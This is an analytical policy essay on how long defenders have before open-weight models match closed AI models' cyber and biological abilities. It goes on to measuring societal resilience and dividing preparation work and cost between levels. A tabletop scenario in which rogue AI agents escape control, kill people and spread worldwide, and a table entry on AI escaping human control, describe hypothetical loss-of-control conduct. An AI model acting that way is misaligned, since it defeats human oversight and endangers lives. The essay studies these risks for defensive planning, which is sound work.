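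Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the gap in general ability has averaged four months since January. The most recent estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed models on 3 December. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

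| Source | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

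Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. It then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. The 64 days matter more for a defender, because someone who started work when Claude Fable 5.1 first reached that score had about two months, not three, before anyone could download a model as good.

The estimated lead also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, in which case the real lead is longer than most of the published figures. Companies may also reach a score before they release anything, though this gives extra warning only to the people they tell. A stolen model, or a reliable way around a closed model's safeguards,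 would cut the lead to almost nothing. For cyber planning, six months is a reasonable working figure and three months a cautious one.

### What a lead time is worth

Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every *h* months. When *T* months have passed, the share still exposed is:

**share exposed = 2^(−T/h)**

If *h* is two months, a three-month lead leaves 2^(−1.5) ≈ 35% of systems exposed, and a six-month lead leaves 2^(−3) = 12.5%. The table shows how much these shares depend on the speed of repair. All the repair speeds are illustrative.

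| Time to fix half of what remains | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 2 months | 35% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 6 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |

Only the ratio of *T* to *h* matters, so repairing twice as fast has the same effect as doubling the lead. Starting late leaves more systems exposed. If a country spends the first month of a three-month lead deciding who is in charge, it has two months left for repairs, and 50% of its systems are still exposed at the end instead of 35%.

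In practice, some machines are never fixed, perhaps because the manufacturer has closed or the hospital can't spare the scanner. If that applies to 10% of systems and the rest follow the formula, a six-month lead leaves about 21% exposed (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.125). Attackers can also search for the systems that are still exposed, so losses may fall more slowly than the exposed share does.

### Attack and defence in software

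The offence-defence balance is how much a technology favours attackers or defenders when both can use it. AI that finds software flaws helps whoever acts on them first. A supplier can write one fix and copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost, which should favour defenders in the long run, but attackers benefit from the delay before people install the fix.

*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies one such delay. The code for a Firefox security fix can become public before users receive the update, and a skilled reader can use it to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. The lead that matters here is the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which the supplier can shorten without restricting anybody's AI.

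Emergency security teams were already strained by then. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) discusses the many critical vulnerabilities disclosed that October and takes the strain as a sign that the system was working, since more people had joined the effort to patch the internet. But the strain could also mean that the system was close to its limit.

AI's ability to attack computer networks has improved quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that two OpenAI models broke into a better-protected network in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model had failed every time. The two newer models had no human help, and AISI hadn't deliberately planted a way in.

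AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test is good evidence of rapid progress but weaker evidence of what would happen to a real company with alert staff. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless said organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, anyone could download a model with similar abilities by about the middle of 2027.

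Defenders can use the best models too. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a defender whose model is six months ahead of an attacker's open model could automate tasks about 2.4 times as long (2^(6/4.7)). Toner thinks defending with newer models can work to some extent, in some cases, but considers it only one part of preparing. Even a hospital with an excellent list of its weaknesses needs staff to fix them.

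### Attack and defence in biology

A biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so AI removes only some of the obstacles. After a release, however, defenders are much worse off than they are in software, because a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture and transport every dose of vaccine and persuade someone to take it. The first fully trialled Covid-19 vaccines reached the Western public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast.

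There is less public evidence on how AI changes this balance than there is for cyber. In 2025 OpenAI reported that several of its tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for this capability had already begun. According to The Next Web, the safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks and refused none of the dual-use tasks, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. CAISI reported a milder result, that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison.

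A lead of a few months is very short for biological defence. If a country needed two years to protect half of its unprotected population, a six-month lead would leave about 84% of that group exposed (2^(−6/24) ≈ 0.84). The country would do better to start before a dangerous model exists. Toner's examples include stockpiles of protective equipment, outbreak monitoring and vaccines that work against a wide range of viruses, none of which depends on knowing which virus is coming.

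She also suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA. This is a downstream measure, but it is still a restriction. Even after a model has spread, a government can limit access to the physical materials needed for a biological attack, whereas software attacks require no comparable materials.

### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can give defenders a lead by letting them use a strong model first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits entirely by itself. The company limited access to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In September, about five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities. OpenAI took up the idea of a "defender's window" in a blueprint that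 October.

Glasswing probably made critical software safer, but the 10,000 vulnerabilities are those defenders found, and each remains dangerous until its supplier writes a fix and users install it. If users had halved the number of vulnerable systems every two months, a five-month lead would have left about 18% (2^(−2.5)) exposed. Attackers can also study published fixes, as the Firefox experiment showed. A programme that finds flaws faster than users can install fixes might therefore help attackers for a while.

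Early access works only if most people don't have it. Giving it to large software suppliers spreads the benefit widely, because their fixes reach all their customers. But it does little for a water company running software that a contractor wrote years ago, or for a clinic whose equipment no longer gets updates. The developer also decides whom to trust with access, so a foreign hospital's protection could depend on the judgement of an American company.

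Governments can share access more widely. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a central team that is exploring how to use frontier models safely in cyber defence across government. A small public body could benefit from such a team without winning a place in a company's programme or hiring its own specialists.

### When resilience is enough

The exposure formula can also show how much lead time a society needs. If *s* is the largest share of exposed systems it is willing to accept, then:

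**lead needed = h × log₂(1/s)**

Suppose hospitals fix half of their remaining vulnerable systems every two months, and the government will accept 5% still exposed. Reaching 5% takes about 4.32 halvings, so the hospitals need 2 × 4.32 ≈ 8.6 months. With a six-month lead, they are 2.6 months short. The government could ask developers to delay release by that long, or it could pay for faster repairs. If the hospitals fixed half of what remained every 1.4 months, they would need no extra delay.

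The acceptable share depends on the harm. For ordinary fraud, 5% may be tolerable because insurance can compensate the victims. For a virus that could kill millions, the acceptable share may be so close to zero that no realistic lead would be long enough. The table applies this reasoning to five threats. Its entries are judgements, and better defences would change some of them.

| Threat | Can victims recover? | Can defences be ready in time? | What to rely on |
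|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted fraud | Mostly, with compensation | Usually | Resilience |
| Attacks on well-maintained software | Usually | Often, if suppliers deliver fixes quickly | Resilience, with early access for defenders |
| Attacks on old hospital or power equipment | Not always, because people may die | Often not | Backups and isolation, plus delayed release |
| An engineered pandemic | No, for those who die | Probably not yet | Restriction of models and materials, plus preparation |
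| AI escaping human control | Possibly never | Nobody knows | Restriction, with containment as a fallback |

Restriction also has to be feasible. It can delay the spread of a capability that only a few companies have, and the delay is most useful if the repairs to be made during it are already funded. Once the capability is in an open-weight model, as advanced hacking now is in GLM-5.3, trying to withdraw it would achieve little, and the money would be better spent fixing the systems at risk.

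## Measuring how exposed and prepared a society is

To work out how much lead time it needs, a country has to know how many of its systems are exposed, how quickly it can fix them, and whether its hospitals and emergency services would cope if the fixes came too late. Assessors can collect indicators, such as the number of hospital beds per person. They can also ask experts how prepared they think the country is, or run an exercise and watch how people respond. These methods can give very different results for the same country.

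### Assessing a country with indicators

Gandhi and colleagues designed the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework to make vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity measurable. An assessor first chooses a risk. The prototype covers cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, partly because AI developers' safety policies already set capability thresholds for both. Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control over AI, but decided that the definitions weren't yet developed enough.

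The second step is to define the constructs, the qualities that matter but that nobody can observe directly. The framework uses the same three for every risk, but what belongs in them changes. A stockpile of antidotes adds to a country's capacity to cope with a chemical attack and does nothing against hackers. The third step is therefore to pick indicators for each construct and each risk. These are some of the prototype's:

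| Construct | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Internet and online banking use; share of businesses that have had a cyber incident | Hospital beds per person; infant mortality; activity of extremist groups |
| Coping capacity | Number of security professionals; rate at which users install software fixes | Medical stockpiles; specialist training for first responders; disease surveillance |
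| Adaptive capacity | Training of future security specialists; security standards for critical infrastructure | Screening of synthetic DNA orders; long-term health emergency planning |

The rate at which users install fixes is almost exactly what a planner needs to estimate how long systems will stay exposed. Other indicators are loose substitutes for what a planner needs to know. For example, the prototype estimates the supply of security professionals from the number of developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, although most developers don't work in security.

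The fourth step is to gather data, either from published statistics or from questionnaires that local officials or outside experts fill in. Officials know their own plans best, but they have a reason to overrate them. Finally, the assessor interprets the results, perhaps by giving an overall score or a label such as "high readiness".

### The trial on Australia

Gandhi and colleagues tried the prototype on Australia, using public data, and found that some indicators conflicted, so an assessor could make the country look safe or fragile by choosing between them. For healthcare capacity, Australia came fifth in the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries' readiness for epidemics, but it had only 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The UN's telecommunications agency put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity,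 yet only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024.

The trial suggested that Australia could improve its medical stockpiles and supply chains, and that it should screen purchases of dangerous materials and train more people to deal with chemical and biological attacks. It also found that government cybersecurity practices and the cyber workforce could be improved. The evidence for some of these gaps is thin. The finding on training rests partly on a survey of six Queensland hospitals, two of which had held such training in the previous year. Another result, a B-minus that the AI model Claude gave Australia's response plan after comparing it with a NATO standard, would be hard for another assessor to check.

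Gandhi and colleagues gave no overall score. The trial was exploratory, and its biggest problem was that they hadn't defined how resilient a country ought to be or collected the same data for other countries, so they couldn't judge whether Australia was prepared enough. Many of their sources were rankings, which can mislead when every country is badly prepared. For example, Australia ranked second in the world for oversight of dual-use research with a score of just 50%, and it didn't require companies to screen synthetic DNA before selling it.

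The prototype would also have given little warning of a failure that Gandhi and colleagues describe. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines and police, and cost more than A$1 billion. The cause was a mistake, not an attack, and none of the prototype's cyber indicators measures how many vital services depend on the same supplier.

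### How weights change the ranking

Anyone who wants an overall score also has to decide how much each construct counts. Suppose country A scores 80 for low vulnerability, 40 for coping capacity and 60 for adaptive capacity, while country B scores 50, 70 and 55. Higher is better in each case. If coping has weight *w* and the other two have a weight of 1, then:

**overall score = (low vulnerability + *w* × coping + adaptive) / (2 + *w*)**

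| Method | Country A | Country B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (*w* = 1) | 60 | 58.3 | A |
| Coping counts double (*w* = 2) | 55 | 61.3 | B |
| Lowest of the three scores | 40 | 50 | B |

The two countries tie when 140 + 40*w* = 105 + 70*w*, or *w* ≈ 1.17. Country B scores higher if assessors weight coping more than about 17% above the other constructs, a difference few of them could defend with evidence.

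Averages also let a strength in one area hide a weakness in another. Country A's low vulnerability raises its average but wouldn't help it treat the injured if an attack succeeded. Assessors who worry about this can multiply the three scores and take the cube root, which penalises uneven results. Both countries score 57.7 by that method.

Different weights can be reasonable, because coping capacity matters more in a sudden attack and adaptive capacity matters more when jobs disappear over ten years. But we have too little data on past AI shocks to calculate the right weights, and the choice depends partly on whose losses people care about most. Gandhi and colleagues want affected communities to help decide which risks take priority. A careful assessor would publish the three scores separately and, if a ranking is unavoidable, state the range of weights over which it holds.

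### Assessing a company

Under the original framework, companies should consider a society's condition before they release AI. In August 2026, Simons and colleagues instead asked how a company's decisions change that condition. Their version covers companies that deploy AI agents, whether or not they also train the underlying models. Spreading agents widely counts towards vulnerability, and tools that let customers stop agents count towards coping capacity. A company adds to adaptive capacity when it tests agents or reports incidents so that others can learn.

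Simons and colleagues took most of their indicators from practices that the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley recommends for managing AI agents. They sorted these practices by construct and added indicators for two subjects the recommendations did not cover: how widely a company deploys its agents and whether it supplies AI tools for defence. They tested the resulting 16 indicators on Microsoft.

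| Construct | Indicators | What Microsoft's documents showed |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reach of deployment; autonomy; describing agents as if they were people; limits on use | Plans for wide deployment and growing autonomy; many sensitive uses lead to an internal review instead of a ban |
| Coping capacity | Rapid intervention; logging; sending risky decisions to people; correcting errors | Strong logging; no commitment to emergency shutdown or to compensating people whom agents harm |
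| Adaptive capacity | Agent identity; incident disclosure; rewards for finding flaws; risk thresholds; capability tests; outside testing; defensive tools; customer controls | Strong on identity, capability tests and defensive tools; weak on incident disclosure and firm limits |

To test Microsoft, Simons and colleagues searched 21 public documents for 306 keywords, read the matches and kept 142 relevant excerpts. Microsoft did best on safety measures it could also sell, and worst on commitments that would conflict with its commercial interests. They expect other companies with similar incentives to show the same pattern, but a test on one company can't confirm that.

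The number of excerpts was a poor guide to the strength of a commitment. Risk thresholds had the most excerpts, with 25, but Microsoft's policy doesn't rule out deploying a model at the highest risk level. Error correction had 15, but the documents mostly used "remediation" to mean fixing a security problem. Simons and colleagues suggest that the density of evidence might one day show where safety and a company's products align. Their results are a reason for caution, because a company could raise its count by publishing more blog posts.

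Two people might also read the same excerpt differently. Simons and colleagues conclude that the documents don't discuss rapid intervention, but they list a Microsoft tool that detects and stops risky actions while an agent is running. They haven't yet checked whether independent readers would assign the same excerpts to the same indicators.

Public documents show only what a company discloses, so a safeguard missing from them may still exist, and one they describe may not work. Simons and colleagues think an undisclosed safeguard is less likely to exist than a disclosed one. That inference is reasonable for a company that publishes as much as Microsoft does, but weaker for a small firm that publishes almost nothing. A regulator could go further by asking for logs and incident records and testing whether a customer can shut an agent down.

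### Asking people how prepared they feel

Surveys can cover many countries quickly. In late 2024, 409 people from 57 countries answered the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), and the organisers kept the 321 they considered qualified. In Europe and North America, 15% of respondents lacked confidence in their country's ability to respond to a major cyberattack on critical infrastructure, compared with 36% in Africa and 42% in Latin America.

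These figures show where professionals are worried, but the sample is too small to rank countries, since 409 people from 57 countries is only about seven per country. Confidence may also be mistaken, because people might feel safe only because their country has never had a serious attack, while those who have just lived through one might know exactly what went wrong.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 31% of respondents had low confidence in their country's response, up from 26% a year earlier. But the new survey had 804 qualified respondents and drew answers from 99 countries, according to the Forum's account of its method, so the mix of respondents had changed. Even if both surveys had used random samples, the margin of error on the difference would have been almost six percentage points, which is larger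 than the five-point change.

Surveys are more reliable when they ask people about things they know first-hand. In the 2026 edition, 64% of respondents said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools, up from 37%. Respondents can get this wrong too, but they can judge their own organisation's processes much more easily than the readiness of a whole country.

### Watching people respond

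An exercise can reveal that no one knows who should act first, even in a country with plenty of specialists and a detailed national response plan. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, 2026) describes tabletop exercises, in which small groups work through a realistic scenario under time pressure. These take less effort to run than technical exercises on a simulated network, or cyber range, and they also suit managers who don't do technical work.

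*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members during a wave of cyberattacks. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the government had funded and publicly supported. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so the government could no longer control the problem through FlowGPT's developer.

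The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so they could not decide what to protect first. They could not judge how dangerous FlowGPT was without relying on its developer. An indicator that only recorded whether each country had a response plan could have missed all three problems.

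*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise with a more extreme scenario, which was run four times in the United States. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, investigators find that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out and are spreading worldwide. For two hours, participants played the president's senior national security advisers, while notetakers recorded what the players wanted to know and which capabilities and plans they lacked.

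The players' preferred response to the attack depended on who or what they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, but if the cause was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to contain it. They couldn't do both, so they asked for faster ways to trace an attack. They also thought the United States had no adequate plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down.

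These are informed opinions about what the country lacks, not observations of it failing. Nobody tried to shut down a real data centre. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The organisers also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs, so differences between the groups are hard to interpret.

RAND, the research organisation behind these American exercises and a partner in the European ones, has since built a larger collection. Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a biological scenario that led to proposals for better disease surveillance and early warning. To measure progress, a government could repeat one scenario with new players after making reforms and record how long the players take to reach the main decisions.

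A stress test comes closer to measuring real performance, because it puts pressure on a working system or a detailed model of one. For example, a hospital might disconnect a ward's computers on a quiet Sunday and have the staff work on paper. Engineers often summarise the result as the total service lost, which is the area between the curves of normal and actual service over time.

Suppose one hospital falls to 40% of normal service for 10 hours, then recovers steadily over the next 20. It loses the equivalent of 0.6 × 10 + ½ × 0.6 × 20 = 12 hours of full service. A second hospital falls only to 70% but takes 80 hours to recover steadily, so it also loses ½ × 0.3 × 80 = 12 hours. The first hospital needs to absorb shocks better, and the second needs to recover faster. The total alone doesn't show this difference, which matters because a deep cut in intensive care can kill patients within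 minutes.

An assessor studying hospitals' readiness for ransomware could use all of these methods. The findings in this table are invented:

| Method | Possible finding | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 90% of hospitals keep offline backups | Whether the backups work |
| Survey | 70% of managers feel prepared | Whether they are right |
| Tabletop exercise | Managers disagree about who may disconnect the network | Whether disconnecting it would stop the attack |
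| Stress test | Restoring patient records takes five days | How the hospital would handle a different kind of attack |

Indicators are cheap enough to collect everywhere, so a sensible approach is to use them to choose where to run the more expensive tests.

### Finding out whether a measure works

Knowing that hospitals recover slowly doesn't show what would speed up their recovery. One way to find out is to forecast the harm, pilot a response, evaluate it, and keep measuring after wider use. The results then inform the next forecast. This cycle resembles the one Bernardi and colleagues propose for adaptation, but puts more emphasis on testing a response before it is widely adopted.

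A government that expects more AI-assisted ransomware could test whether monthly recovery drills are worth the staff time by picking 10 of 20 hospitals at random to hold them. After a year, it would give all 20 a surprise test on copies of their systems. If the hospitals with drills restored their records in two days and the others took five, the government would have a good reason to extend the drills. It could then check whether recovery from real attacks also got faster.

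The government couldn't rely on real attacks for an answer. If 2% of hospitals suffer a serious attack each year, a group of 20 can expect one every two and a half years, which is far too few for a comparison. Waiting for an engineered pandemic would be dangerous as well as impractical. Evaluators therefore have to rely on substitutes such as restoration time in a drill, but a hospital that does well in a drill could still fail if a real attacker destroys the backups first.

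AI also changes during the year-long pilot. Open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability by only six or seven months, so a defence that worked at the start may face much stronger attacks by the end. Restoration time should remain a useful measure for longer than, say, the share of staff who spot a certain style of phishing message, because it depends less on how the attackers got in.

Few measures for AI risks have gone through such a cycle. Some researchers have run trials of training for individuals, and procedures for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, but there is little evidence of how well most measures work when AI is involved. Gandhi and colleagues describe their own indicators as provisional and call for better evidence of how AI harms come about. Simons and colleagues propose comparing companies' results with records of incidents to see whether those that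 do well on an indicator have fewer or milder failures. Until somebody does this, a high score under either version of the framework is only a plausible sign of safety.

Experience with pandemics shows why the comparison matters. The Global Health Security Index, which supplied many of the health figures for Australia, existed before Covid-19, so researchers could check its scores against what happened. Countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, but part of that link seems to reflect wealth and generally stronger institutions. The link was also much weaker for islands. Some had kept the virus out at the border, an ability the index didn't measure well.

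## Dividing the work and the cost between levels

Even a well-tested measure protects nobody until someone has the job of carrying it out and the money to do it. Four questions help to assign a task to the individual, organisational, national or international level:

- Who has the information?
- Who has the power to act?
- Who bears the loss if nobody acts?
- How far does the harm travel?

The level with both the information and the power to act should normally do the work. If several levels qualify, the lowest will usually act fastest. But that level may not have enough reason to act if most of the loss falls on other people or the harm spreads widely. A higher level may then have to pay, set a minimum standard or coordinate.

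| Task | Information | Power to act | Who bears the loss | Reach of the harm | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a cloned voice | The person who takes the call | That person, and the bank that sends the money | The victim or the bank | Usually one household or firm | Individuals, with banks as a backstop |
| Keeping a manual fallback | Ward staff and managers | The hospital | Patients and the hospital | Neighbouring hospitals | The hospital, to a national minimum |
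| Patching software | The supplier knows the flaw; the user knows which machines have it | The supplier writes the fix; the user installs it | Users and their customers | Everyone who runs the software | Both organisations, with national deadlines for vital services |
| Stockpiling medicines | Health agencies | Mainly governments | Patients | A region or the whole country | The national level, with a few days' supply in hospitals |
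| Warning other countries | The country that detects the threat first | Its government | Mostly other countries | Across borders | National governments, through an international body |

Someone who gets a call from a cloned voice may not be able to hear anything wrong with it, so their task is to ring back on a number they already know. The bank can't hear the call, but it can hold a suspicious payment. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund many victims of bank-transfer fraud, which gives them a reason to hold such payments.

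A higher level can sometimes do the work more cheaply, as with stockpiling medicines. Suppose each of ten regions would need 100,000 doses in an outbreak, but no more than two regions ever have an outbreak at once. Separate stockpiles would require a million doses, and a shared one only 200,000. A pandemic that hit all ten regions together would require a million doses either way, so the government has to decide which kind of outbreak to prepare for.

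Warnings pose a different problem, because a country can be harmed by issuing one. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, several governments restricted travel from southern Africa within days. Restrictions like these may discourage the country that has the information from sharing it.

### Three models of how levels work together

Assigning each task separately doesn't show how the levels affect each other. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described them as a hierarchy, with government at the top, followed by regulators, companies, managers and the staff who do the hazardous work. Laws, policies and plans go down the hierarchy, and reports of what is really happening go up. Each level needs those reports to correct its instructions, so control fails when the reports are late, wrong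 or missing.

Rasmussen also expected organisations to drift towards accidents. Managers look for savings and staff for easier ways to work, which pushes everyday practice towards the limit of what is safe. For example, a hospital might cut its recovery drills from monthly to yearly while its IT contractor stops testing the backups and the ministry inspects less often because nothing has gone wrong. Each decision looks reasonable to the person who makes it, but together they leave the hospital unable to recover from an ordinary phishing attack.

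*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2019) applies several methods, including one based on Rasmussen's hierarchy, to the 2018 accident in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of drivers and Arizona's oversight of testing. Blaming only the driver would have left the other weaknesses in place.

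The driving system wasn't general-purpose AI, and Uber both developed and operated it. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model usually depends on a developer outside its chain of command, perhaps in another country. The developer may change the model without the hospital's managers or health ministry having any say, so a single hierarchy leaves out an important part of the risk.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric governance, in which many decision-making centres overlap and none controls all the others. Her research on American police forces found that small and medium-sized forces often did at least as well as large ones at patrol work, while crime laboratories worked better at a larger scale. The best size depended on the task, which is why the four questions need separate answers for each task.

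In a polycentric system, one centre's mistake needn't spread to the others, and they can copy whatever works. But in a 2010 paper on climate change, Ostrom listed problems with such systems, including free riding, inconsistent policies and "leakage", in which a harmful activity moves to a place with weaker rules. An AI company could similarly move a risky service to another country.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp applied this debate to AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). Drawing on the history of other international regimes, they found that a central body could have more political power and avoid duplicated work, but could also be slow and brittle. They warned that locking in a badly designed institution might be worse than leaving governance fragmented. This is a strong argument for keeping several centres while the risks are changing quickly, though someone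 still has to check that every important task is assigned.

The third model, from Choung, David and Seberger's *A Multilevel Framework for AI Governance* (2023), links governments, corporations and citizens through trust based on competence, integrity and benevolence. A hospital might trust a developer's competence, for example, but doubt its benevolence because the developer profits from selling more AI. Choung and colleagues argue that ethical principles won't turn into practice without a governance structure. In their model, governments hold companies to account from above, and the public does so from below through its demands.

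They also warn that relying only on citizens, who may know little about the risks, would be unrealistic, unfair and, in the long term, possibly negligent. Some people already feel they have so little control over their data that they have given up trying, a reaction called "digital resignation".

Choung and colleagues' model suggests that mistrust can stop people from reporting problems or following warnings, although they don't set out a theory of accidents. Too much trust is also dangerous, since people sometimes assume that a machine is accurate and unbiased just because it is a machine. Their framework is conceptual and mostly concerns trust in AI, so it gives less guidance on emergencies than the other two models.

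A national plan needs the checks from all three models. Suppose a nurse notices that an AI agent has started changing drug orders. An analyst using Rasmussen's model would check whether the nurse's report could reach someone able to stop the agent. One using Ostrom's would also check whether other hospitals or an outside body could spot the fault if the nurse's managers missed it, and one using the trust model would check whether the nurse believed that reporting it was safe and worthwhile.

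### Common faults between levels

A gap exists when a necessary task is assigned to nobody. Gaps usually become apparent during exercises, when participants wait for each other or name different people as responsible. The officials in the European exercises on AI misuse had no agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis, so a body with emergency powers might not have known when to use them. Gaps are easy to miss when reading plans because each organisation's plan can be complete.

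Duplicated duties can be just as harmful. A hospital under attack might have to send similar reports to its health ministry, the data protection regulator and the national cyber agency while its few technicians are trying to get the wards running again. Conflicting instructions are another sign of duplication. Some overlap is useful, since a second inspector can catch what the first missed, but only if each does a full check instead of relying on the other.

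An improbably good record is often the first sign that reports aren't getting through. If 20 hospitals report no near misses in a year, they may be very safe, or their staff may be afraid of blame. An assessor could check by sending staff harmless fake phishing emails. If staff avoid 90 of 100 but report only five, they can recognise the threat, but the security team hears about very little of it.

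An organisation may also have a duty without the means to carry it out. Typical signs are missed deadlines, repeated exemptions and plans that depend on unfilled jobs. Low compliance can be another, as with the cybersecurity practices that few Australian government bodies met, but a low rate alone doesn't show whether an organisation lacks money, skill or commitment. Stricter rules would help only if it lacks commitment. A town clinic with no security specialist needs a shared service or more money before a new deadline will help.

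### Why firms invest too little

A firm can have the information, power and money to act and still decide not to. Suppose a measure would cost a firm $1 million, save it $0.6 million in expected losses and save other people $3 million. An electricity company deciding whether to isolate its control systems might be in this position, because most of the damage from a power cut falls on its customers.

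**gain to the firm = 0.6 − 1 = −$0.4 million**

**gain to society = 0.6 + 3 − 1 = $2.6 million**

The firm declines, although society would gain $2.6 million. Economists call the benefit to others a positive externality. The customers could in principle pay the missing $0.4 million together, but each would be better off letting the others pay.

Governments can change the firm's decision in several ways. All the policy settings in this table are illustrative.

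| Policy | What changes for the firm | Firm's gain from acting | Does it act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | −$0.4 million | No |
| Liability | It would otherwise pay for a fifth of the harm to others | $0.2 million | Yes |
| Insurance with a fixed premium | The insurer pays the firm's own losses either way | −$1 million | No |
| Insurance with a $0.6 million discount | The discount replaces the firm's own saving | −$0.4 million | No |
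| Subsidy | The government pays $0.5 million of the cost | $0.1 million | Yes |
| Procurement | The firm wins a public contract with $0.7 million profit | $0.3 million | Yes |
| Compulsory standard | It avoids an expected penalty of $0.5 million | $0.1 million | Yes |

Liability makes a firm pay for harm it causes. In this example, liability needs to cover only about 13% of the harm to others (0.4 ÷ 3) for the firm to break even. Even that share may be difficult to recover with AI, because victims might have to prove whether the developer, the deployer or an attacker was responsible. A firm also can't pay more than it owns. If it has $50 million and causes $1 billion of harm, its victims can recover at most 5% from the firm itself.

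The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have become a catastrophe too large to compensate. The firm would then bear some of the cost of a catastrophe before one happened. This works only if smaller failures come first and courts can judge how close each one came to something worse.

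Subsidies work without a lawsuit, but the government doesn't know which firms need them. If it gives $0.5 million each to ten firms and six would have acted anyway, it spends $5 million to get four extra measures. The spending is still worthwhile if each extra measure saves others $3 million. Procurement costs less to administer because the government is already buying something, but it affects only firms that want public contracts.

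A compulsory standard applies to every firm in a sector, including competitors that might otherwise save money by doing nothing, but it can force some firms to spend too much. If the same measure at a small firm would save others only $0.2 million, requiring it would leave society $0.2 million worse off. A better standard might apply only to firms above a certain size, or specify how quickly firms must restore service and let each choose how.

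### Where insurance stands

Insurance doesn't give a firm a reason to prevent harm to others unless the firm is liable for that harm. If firms are liable, insurers have a reason to charge careful firms less and refuse reckless ones. Insurers can also compensate victims when the firm can't afford to. But they need to know which precautions work, and there is little evidence on that for most AI risks.

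General insurers were becoming more cautious about AI at the start of 2026. That January, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The Financial Times had reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. A firm could therefore wrongly believe that its ordinary policy covers a chatbot's mistakes.

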